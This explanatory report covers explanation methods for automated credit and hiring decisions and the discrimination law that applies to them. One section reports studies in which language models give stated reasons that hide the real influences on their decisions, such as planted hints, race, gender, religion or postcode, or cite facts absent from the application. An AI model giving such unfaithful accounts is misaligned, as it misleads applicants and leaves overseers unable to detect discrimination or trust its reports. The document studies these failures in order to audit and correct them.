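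The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender takes off another 10 points if someone has been in their job for less than 3 years and also has card use above 55%. The applicant meets both conditions and the average applicant meets neither. If we start with the average applicant's values and change them to the applicant's one at a time, the penalty applies when the second of these two inputs changes. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the penalty, and the attributions become −20, −15 and −15. Splitting the penalty evenly is a sensible convention, but no fact about the model makes it the right one.

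Removing an input also means choosing what to put in its place, because a model with three inputs cannot run on two. SHAP software commonly uses values from a sample of other people's records, runs the model on each and averages the results. This treats the inputs as unrelated and can produce impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the job. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid one such problem by treating a card's balance, limit and percentage used as a single input, since nobody can change one of the three alone.

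The alternative is to fill in the missing inputs only from people who match the applicant on the inputs already revealed. This keeps the records realistic, but an input that the model ignores can be assigned part of the score. Even if the model gives postcode a weight of zero, revealing the applicant's postcode changes her expected income, and therefore her expected score. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way and offer the first method as an approximation. The difference matters to lenders because, under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons they give must relate only to factors the system actually scored.

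### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates which inputs affect the score for records similar to this applicant's. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The method makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation. Formally, it picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the error in imitating the real model f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

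Applied to the scorecard, LIME would roughly recover the scorecard's weights. Ranking them requires putting dollars, years and percentages on a common scale. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses the standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ. If that is $20,000 for income, 4 years for job length and 30 points for card use, the effects are 20, 20 and 30, and card use ranks first.

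The three calculations each give a different main reason for the same applicant. LIME's, in the form used here, is the least suitable for a notice. Because the scorecard's weights are the same for everyone, LIME would put card use first for every applicant, including one who has borrowed nothing on her cards. This result shows what the model is sensitive to, which can differ from what counted against her. LIME's default software setting comes closer to giving a reason, because it sorts each input into four bands and estimates the effect of being in the applicant's band.

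### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a lender to approve a rejected application. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had argued that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, proposed the approach with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method searches for the record closest to the applicant's that would get the desired result. It needs only the model's outputs, so the lender does not have to disclose the model.

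The applicant needs 50 more points. Any one of three changes would be enough: an income of $90,000, 12 years in her job, or card use of 10%. She could also combine smaller changes. With an income of $50,000, 4 years in her job and card use of 30%, she would score 50 + 20 − 30 = 40.

Which of these is "closest" depends on the distance measure. In the standard deviations above, the card-only change is 1.7 units, and the income-only and job-only changes are 2.5 each. The combination is 2.0 if one adds up its three changes, and about 1.2 if one measures in a straight line. So the lender would report the card change under the first measure and the combination under the second, and the applicant will never see which measure the lender used.

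Some of the changes are also more useful to her than others. She can pay down a card, but reaching 12 years in the job will take her another ten, and by then her income and the lender's model will probably both have changed. Attributions have a similar weakness, since the input with the largest share may be one she can't do much about. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes measuring this by the proportion of rejected applicants who could win approval by changing the input that an attribution highlights.

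Real models allow far more counterfactual explanations. Using German loan data, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 different ones for each person. They also found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model held for another that had made the same decision about a typical applicant, so advice based on this year's model may be wrong if the lender uses a different model next year.

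A counterfactual is close to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the phone contract case, but it fits American credit law less well. The CFPB's commentary bars lenders from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, and "card use of 10% would have been enough" omits income and job length. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) traces the mismatch to the origins of the two ideas. Principal reasons come from law, so they lack a precise definition and many kinds of explanation can satisfy them.

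### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

The researchers then ran six attribution methods on four datasets and measured how often pairs of methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same sign. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, with 20 inputs, than on data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, with seven. This is probably because more inputs give the methods more ways to differ. When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, in 86% of responses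 the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

Later work on credit data has found similar results. On the German data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that three variants of SHAP agreed on the ten most important inputs, while LIME shared only six of them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model trained with 26,064 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random selections of ten would share about six. The methods' rankings agreed so weakly that chance could explain the agreement.

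Patel reports more reassuring findings from a model that predicts income from census data. When Patel replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, the amount that SHAP attributed to age changed by more than random variation in all six versions of the test, though the predicted category changed for at most 5.8% of people. But the ranking of inputs barely moved, and the top three typically stayed the same. The ranking matters more for a credit notice, which lists reasons without amounts. When Patel reran each method with nothing changed, LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's.

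*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings of inputs across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept fairly stable ranks, while others moved a lot. If that holds elsewhere, a lender can have some confidence in the first reason on a notice and less in the third or fourth.

To judge which explanation is right, researchers test for faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the prediction changes sharply. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these tests, though both seem reasonable, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude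 that "faithful" is an incomplete specification, and that whoever picks a test has to justify it by what the explanation is for. When they applied this reasoning to an American bank's proposed procedure for selecting credit reasons, they found that the legal setting supported some of the bank's choices and left others open.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a method that measures distance from the average should give different results from one that measures sensitivity. But the law requires "principal reasons" or "the main elements of the decision" without specifying which of these quantities to use, so the company gets to choose.

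### When the company would rather not be challenged

Bordt and colleagues think this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the law's purposes. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the model to work well, from adversarial ones, where the giver and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may want to show that the lender discriminated, and the lender would prefer an explanation that doesn't help her do so.

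They first observe that people can contest a decision or do better next time only if the explanation is true. They then argue that a complex model has no single true reason for an output, only many defensible summaries. The company picks the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. In one of their tests, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but had different SHAP explanations for a case on which they agreed. A company can therefore choose the summary that suits it without saying anything false. Companies can also make explanations deliberately misleading.

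An outside examiner cannot easily correct this either. To check an explanation, an examiner must at least be able to run the model on cases of their choosing. But anyone who can do that can test the model for discrimination directly, without the explanation.

This last step is convincing for regulators and auditors, but much less so for applicants. An applicant cannot run the lender's model, and the notice may be the only information she has. Even a self-serving explanation can be useful to her if it includes a detail she can check, such as a wrong date of employment. The law narrows the lender's choice a little, since the CFPB's commentary accepts only results close to one of its two comparisons. Still, the lender in the example can choose between "income" and "length of employment" as the first reason. If it worries about claims from people who recently took parental leave, it has an obvious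 motive to prefer income.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

An engineer who has to comply with the AI Act still has to pick a method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to make that choice systematic ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). They rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three concern faithfulness, such as whether the explanation names only inputs that mattered, two concern robustness, such as whether similar cases get similar explanations, and two concern how short and how detailed the explanation is. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

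A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each provision of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partial one 0.5. The final score averages the weighted ratings within each of the three groups and then across the groups, with a maximum of 1. A method scores 0 if it gives the wrong kind of explanation, for example if it describes the model in general when the provision requires reasons for one decision.

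| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanations for affected people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14: instructions and human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

(Anchors produces short if-then rules, RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to build a set of rules, and partial dependence plots are curves that show how the average output changes with one input.)

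SHAP ranks first each time, even when the researchers vary the legal weights by up to 0.2. For Article 86, their formula gives LIME only 0.40. The order below SHAP means very little, however. Two other methods, including a popular tool for generating counterfactuals, also score 0.67, so second and fifth place are about 0.01 apart.

SHAP's lead depends heavily on its top ratings of 5 on two measures of faithfulness. The researchers reserve that rating for exact Shapley values and acknowledge that the common approximations can be less faithful. If both ratings were 3, SHAP's score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, slightly below Anchors. The sensitivity test did not vary these ratings. Even an exact Shapley value depends on the choice of comparison group, which the Act doesn't specify.

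Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. They left out models that are readable by design, so the ranking does not help a company decide whether to use one instead. They also did not test whether people understand the SHAP explanations they receive, although Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful".

### The case for justification

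Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, believes that most ordinary borrowers would not understand the output of technical explanation tools. In earlier studies, lawyers who saw such output were unsure how to interpret it. Górski calls compliance by technical explanation a "regulatory fiction" and argues that lenders should have to justify their decisions instead.

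The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the grounds they can give for it (the context of justification). A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, and the losing party can attack any of the three. Nobody expects the judge to describe the brain processes behind the decision as well. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions in the same way, by citing the relevant facts, laws and contract terms.

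For consumer credit, the legal basis would be the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of it, including the logic of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. This right covers partly automated assessments, so it reaches further than the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. Górski reads "significance" and "effects" as requiring more than a description of the algorithm. He also thinks that for credit scoring this right displaces Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to explanation.

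A justification would tell the applicant why the lender uses a factor, which no attribution does. For time in the job, the lender would have to write that people who have recently changed jobs default more often, that the law allows it to consider this, and that her record shows two years. She could then dispute the statistics, the law or the record.

But a lender can write a persuasive justification for a decision it made on other grounds. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied", and a justification that departs from that would be worse than a clumsy attribution. The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks, because a higher court can review a judge's reasons, while a lender's letter goes to one person who may have no means of checking it. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft the justifications, but acknowledges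 that they sometimes present false information as fact. The proposal therefore works best as an addition to faithful reasons, and a lender should have to state what its model did before defending it.

### Attributions for developers, readable models for decisions

Even critics accept that attributions are useful inside the company. Górski concedes that engineers can use them to look for bugs and biases, and Bordt and colleagues count debugging among the cooperative settings where post-hoc explanations help. Suppose attributions show a developer that job length dominates the scores of hundreds of applicants, and the developer then discovers that the database records a missing start date as zero years. The attributions only have to be roughly right, because the developer, unlike an applicant, can check the data.

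It is less certain how much attributions help developers in practice. Krishna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists misunderstood these tools and could not use them effectively for debugging.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read. If a simple explanation matched a complex model perfectly, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some people, and nobody can be sure which. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, as credit records do.

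Lenders have been reluctant to give up complex models, mainly because of accuracy. Pratama and Tseng describe the advantage of these models over simple statistical ones in credit benchmarks as "material but not overwhelming", but large enough that institutions don't want to lose it. Their results suggest that the gains shrink as complexity grows. Their combination of five models caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a well-tuned random forest, and reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. A random forest averages many decision trees and is not readable either, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a readable model. A lender could find out by training one on its own data, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the result before accepting that a complex model is necessary.

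Krishna and colleagues mention an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing the models' mistakes. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on how they fare when the company and the applicant have opposing interests.

Although the invented scorecard is as readable as a model can be, its lender could truthfully give either income or job length as the main reason for the refusal. The applicant can resolve this ambiguity only if she sees the weights and can do the calculation herself. A duty to use readable models would not make that possible unless lenders also had to disclose the models, which they would resist. SCHUFA, for example, withheld its weights, among other details, as a trade secret.

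## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its actual reasons

Some employers and lenders now screen applications with large language models. Unlike a scorecard, such a model can't be read to see how it reached a decision, but it can write a fluent reason for any decision. Under a prompt reproduced in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), a model decides on a loan and, if it refuses, writes the applicant a note listing the main reasons. A compliance team might well file that note as the statement of principal reasons that credit law requires.

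The prompt is a reason for caution. It tells the model that its previous decision on the file was wrong, then instructs it to decide again and write the note as if this were the first evaluation.

### The reason is a further output

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the instructions, the application and what the model has already written. If the model outputs "reject" and then a reason, it generates the reason as a plausible continuation of text that already contains the rejection. No built-in step identifies which parts of the application led to the decision.

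Many systems instead have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before deciding. The reasoning can then affect the decision. But the model still has the whole application as input, so a name or a postcode can also affect the decision directly, or affect which arguments the model writes down.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it picked the 54-year-old woman in 70%. None of its explanations cited gender. One cited the 54-year-old's age and experience, although the model had usually rejected the man with the same age and experience.

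### Two hundred pairs of CVs

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the decision. Luo and colleagues call an unfaithful explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites something that didn't.

To test whether a model's explanations omit reasons, researchers change one input and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions that input. Suppose an employer makes 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in postcode, one from a rich area and one from a poor one. The model's decision changes in 30 pairs, and the explanation mentions the postcode in 3 of them. The model disclosed the postcode's effect in 3/30 = 10% of the cases where it changed the decision. The calculation leaves out the other 170 pairs because the postcode didn't change the decision in those.

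Some of the 30 changes may be due to chance, since many models give different answers when run twice on the same text. If 6 of 200 decisions change when the employer reruns identical CVs, perhaps 24 of the 30 changes are due to the postcode, and the disclosure rate could be as high as 3/24, or 12.5%. The direction of the changes also helps distinguish the postcode's effect from chance. If the CV with the poor postcode missed out on the interview in 26 of the 30 pairs and got it in 4, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 tries.

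Changing one detail of an application to see whether the model's decision changes can miss influences. If an applicant lacks a required licence and also has the wrong postcode, and either would be enough for a rejection, changing only the postcode won't change the decision. The two versions must also differ in only one respect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that models described women in warmer and less assertive terms than men with identical work histories. But the researchers had also added gender-typical adjectives to the CVs, and the difference was largely associated with those adjectives. Names, honorifics and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect on the wording.

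### From planted hints to loan files

Miles Turpin and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they showed models a few solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it with reasoning that did not mention the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biasing features of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

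In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and somewhat blunter hints, such as a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a Stanford professor. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size barely predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure, which Young attributes to the blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. The definition affects the rate,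 since two automated ways of judging the same answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

Young also found, using a rough keyword count, that the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A notice to an applicant would normally contain the final answer, so an employer that keeps only the notice discards the better record of the model's reasons.

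Models' stated reasons are no more reliable in hiring decisions than in exam questions with planted hints. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs with names suggesting different races and genders, and told them not to discriminate. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. In one such setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed on 63 CVs, but its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

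*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for features that affect a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasoning. A language model proposes features that might matter, and software produces applications with and without each one. A feature counts as hidden if it shifts decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

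Models do disclose some influences. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded many candidate influences because the models' reasoning cited them, including how close a job applicant lived to the workplace. A model that treats distance as an acceptable reason could therefore do much better on the postcode test than the invented model did.

Models can also make the opposite error of giving reasons that have no basis in their input. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four models 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. Each model received each application twice, once with the real neighbourhood, where an ethnic minority was concentrated, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income. The models had to approve or deny each application and choose from nine standard reasons for a denial. The applications contained no credit history,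 but one model, adapted for finance, cited it in 52.6% of denials for majority-Black areas of Georgia and 45.9% of denials for the White versions of the same applications.

Another model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions would have found very little. But it gave the reason "other" in 51.3% of denials for Hispanic areas of New York, against 7.7% for the White versions. Applicants can't act on "other", and it probably falls short of the specific reasons that Regulation B requires. Telling the models to be fair increased the number of comparisons in which they gave "other" significantly more often for minority areas from 20 to 35 out of 60. These were small models working from files with little information, in a prompt format most of them were not built for, so the percentages may not apply to a system a bank would buy.

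### Evidence that the explanations carry information

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think tests built on planted influences give too bleak a picture. They ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a similar case. A second model sees a decision about, say, one patient and guesses the decision about another who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

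gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% counts as a 30% gain, because it is 9 of the 30 points possible. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that an outside observer doesn't have.

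The explanations are therefore better than noise, but 5 to 15% of them were so misleading that all five predicting models made the wrong prediction. An engineer who reads hundreds of explanations to learn how a model generally behaves can tolerate that error rate, but an applicant gets only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

### Can a lender send the model's reasons?

American credit law and the EU's Court of Justice both require the reasons that actually led to the individual decision. If an applicant was refused because of their postcode but the notice cites short employment, the notice is wrong even if the employment really was short. On the evidence so far, a lender that copies the model's stated reasons into its notices cannot show that those reasons meet either requirement.

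The omission also defeats one purpose of the notices. Shanklin and colleagues trace them to Congress's belief that creditors will discriminate less if they must explain their decisions. The requirement deters discrimination only if the explanation would reveal it. A model that always writes an acceptable-sounding reason removes that deterrent, even if nobody at the lender lies.

Loan officers also give false reasons, sometimes without realising it. But a lender can cheaply rerun a model thousands of times on the same file with a different postcode, which it can't do with a loan officer, so it is harder to excuse a lender that never ran this test.

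A safer arrangement is to have another system make the decision and use the language model only to write the explanation. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example based on German credit data. A separate model estimated a 70% credit risk, against a limit of 25%, and SHAP attributed the refusal mainly to the length of the loan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these figures into a letter, and every figure in the letter matched its source. Such a letter is only as good as the attribution it reports, and the lender still has all the freedom of choice that attribution methods allow, but someone can at least check the wording against a record.

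### Checking the reason against the file

One reply to the sceptics is that a stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the decision. If a rejection letter gives a missing qualification as the reason, anyone can check the CV. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) build this check into their audit of CV screening in *Can AI Judge You?*, but note that agreement with the CV doesn't establish what happened inside the model.

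The check would catch many false reasons. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small models choose between candidate answers to quiz questions and state what was missing from one they had ruled out. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was in the text. The invented credit histories in the mortgage study would fail the same check.

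A reason could pass that test by being true, even if it had no effect on the decision. Rastogi therefore also supplied the missing fact to see whether the choice changed. In one set of models, adding the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A second set showed no clear effect. A lender could run the same check on its own refusals. If a notice gives four months of employment as the reason, the lender could change the record to four years and run the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, either other factors also prevented approval or the stated reason had no effect.

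### Splitting the decision into recorded steps

An employer can also have the model rate each required qualification separately, instead of giving an overall verdict. Ordinary software then applies a fixed rule to the ratings, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a required licence. The employer keeps the rule and the ratings on file, so a reviewer can see how the ratings led to the decision. The applicant's postcode can still influence the ratings, however, because a language model produces them.

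Roy and colleagues compared six assessment formats, including ratings by qualification, on 210 CVs. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts, and when models compared two candidates, the order of presentation affected which one they chose. The researchers found little or no bias by name. These results are evidence about how well the formats work, but they don't show whether the recorded steps cause the models' assessments.

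Luo and colleagues tested that more directly with questions designed to bring out stereotypes. Models split each question into parts, answered the parts separately and combined the answers. For one mid-sized model, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations cited rose only from 0.73 to 0.78, and the number of hidden influences did not fall. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still has all the information when it chooses the parts. An employer that fixes the questions in advance and gives the model only the relevant lines of the CV should do better.

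Their remedy changes the decision to fit the explanation. A second model deletes any information the explanation didn't mention, and the first model decides again using what is left. If the explanation doesn't mention the postcode, the final decision can't use it. This reduced the number of hidden influences in the same model from 12 to 6, but did not reduce them in a smaller model that cited different factors each time it ran. Deleting a postcode also leaves in the name of the local school, which can reveal the same area.

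Where the law is a rule, the decision need not come from the language model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) works through a dispute over CalFresh, California's food benefit, in which a county proposed to stop payments because the claimant's income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The framework encodes the facts and rules for a solver, a program that deduces what follows from them. A correct reason from such a system can still mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when two rules independently require a refusal, a claimant who fixes only the problem named in the refusal letter will be refused again.

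### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations directly, and may eventually be able to identify the causes of a decision when the model's own explanation is only a plausible account. Karvonen and Marks recorded the average internal activity of open models on texts about different races and genders, and used the differences to find a "direction" for each attribute. They then set the model's activity along those directions to a neutral midpoint while it read a CV. The gaps in interview rates typically shrank to under 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. This is good evidence that the directions help cause the bias, but the researchers had to know in advance which attributes to look for.

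Finding the reasons for a decision without knowing them in advance is harder. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looked for internal attributes that distinguish hired from rejected candidates. Artificially adjusting the strength of "adaptability" or "collaboration" changed the chance of a hire, but hired and rejected candidates differed only slightly on every attribute. Neither study produced a list of principal reasons for one rejected applicant. Both kinds of intervention also require access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

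## What the law means by fairness

The job applicant may know that she was denied an interview because of a career gap, but whether the employer had the right to count it depends on discrimination law. That law protects people on listed grounds such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. Otherwise it leaves employers and lenders free to make arbitrary decisions. For example, an employer could probably reject every application written in green ink without breaking the law.

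American and European discrimination statutes do not specify how large a gap between groups makes a practice unlawful. Judges look for a gap, then ask the company why it uses the practice and whether it could use a different one.

### Treatment and impact in American law

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A model that subtracts points for being female is the clearest example, and accuracy doesn't justify it. The Los Angeles water and power department once required female employees to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held this unlawful in 1978, although nobody disputed the statistics. If a company doesn't use the characteristic openly, the claimant has to show that it was the real reason for the treatment, which usually means proving intent.

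Disparate impact requires no intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), about a power company that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school and 12% of Black men. White employees who had got those jobs before the requirement were doing them perfectly well without a diploma. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. A case has three steps:

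1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that meets the same need with a smaller gap, which the employer refuses to adopt.

In the hiring example, 50% of men and 34% of women reached the cut-off of 60. The applicant would first have to show that the penalty for career gaps causes much of that difference, for which she needs data on all 800 applicants. The employer would then need evidence that people with gaps do the job worse. Showing that the model predicts whom managers used to hire would not be enough, since the managers may have been wrong about gaps. If the employer has good evidence, the applicant could propose replacing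 the penalty with a longer skills test. Only the first step depends on a number, and the statute doesn't specify how large it has to be.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law makes a similar division through directives, which member states turn into national law. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than someone else in a comparable situation. That other person, called the comparator, may be hypothetical. For example, a woman can argue that the employer would have interviewed a man with her record. The law allows direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, though those for age are wider. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, a similar result to the American pension case.

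Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The company can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, a test lawyers call proportionality. A means is not necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. Under European law, the company therefore has to address alternatives as part of its defence, whereas under American law the claimant has to produce one, which is harder for someone who has never seen the model.

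Once European claimants show facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove there was none, but the claimants still have to find those facts. Galina Meister, a systems engineer whom a German company rejected twice without an interview, wanted to know whether it had hired someone else. In 2012 the Court held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose any information as a factor suggesting discrimination.

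Protection also varies by ground and by type of decision. The EU directives forbid ethnic discrimination in both jobs and services, but they cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. A lender that gives older borrowers lower credit scores may therefore break a national law without breaking these directives.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known number in this field comes from American officials. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, and other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

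impact ratio = (people selected from the group ÷ applicants from the group) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring model's ratio is 0.68 at a cut-off of 60, which would generally count as such evidence.

The guidelines let agencies excuse an employer that fails the rule and pursue one that passes it. Suppose an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 1 of 5 women. The ratio is 0.4, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 0.8, so the failure may be due to chance. If a large company selects 50% of 20,000 men and 42% of 20,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but it has selected 1,600 fewer women than men, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers who copy only the 0.8 threshold into their software lose the agencies' discretion. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches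 to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises this use of a single ratio and a fixed threshold because it produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. The problem gets worse when auditors examine combinations such as older Black women, because each group is smaller. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and flag when there is too little data to tell.

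Courts don't have to follow the four-fifths rule. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the guidelines that contain the rule are advice. In 1988, four Supreme Court justices described the ratio as no more than a rule of thumb. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 can win by justifying its practice, and one with a ratio of 0.9 can lose.

A good overall ratio does not settle a case either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person who failed it as well as the group.

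The rule may soon lose its official backing. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the White House received a proposal in October 2026 to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action on the Uniform Guidelines in November and an effective date in January 2027, and would let other agencies keep applying them. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, but employers would have less guidance on which gaps should concern them.

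### The argument that fairness cannot be automated

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no formula can replace the European legal test. They point out that the directives leave open the main questions of which groups to compare, how serious a disadvantage must be, and what counts as evidence of it. Legislators did this deliberately so that judges could consider the circumstances of each case.

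Their next premise is that judges have not since filled the gaps with fixed numbers. British law once protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. In 1999 the Court of Justice thought this gap did not look large enough to show indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap might suffice if it persisted. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords, then the highest court, found that the gap had persisted and was large enough. The Lords still upheld the condition because the government had justified it. Neither court set a threshold that an engineer could use.

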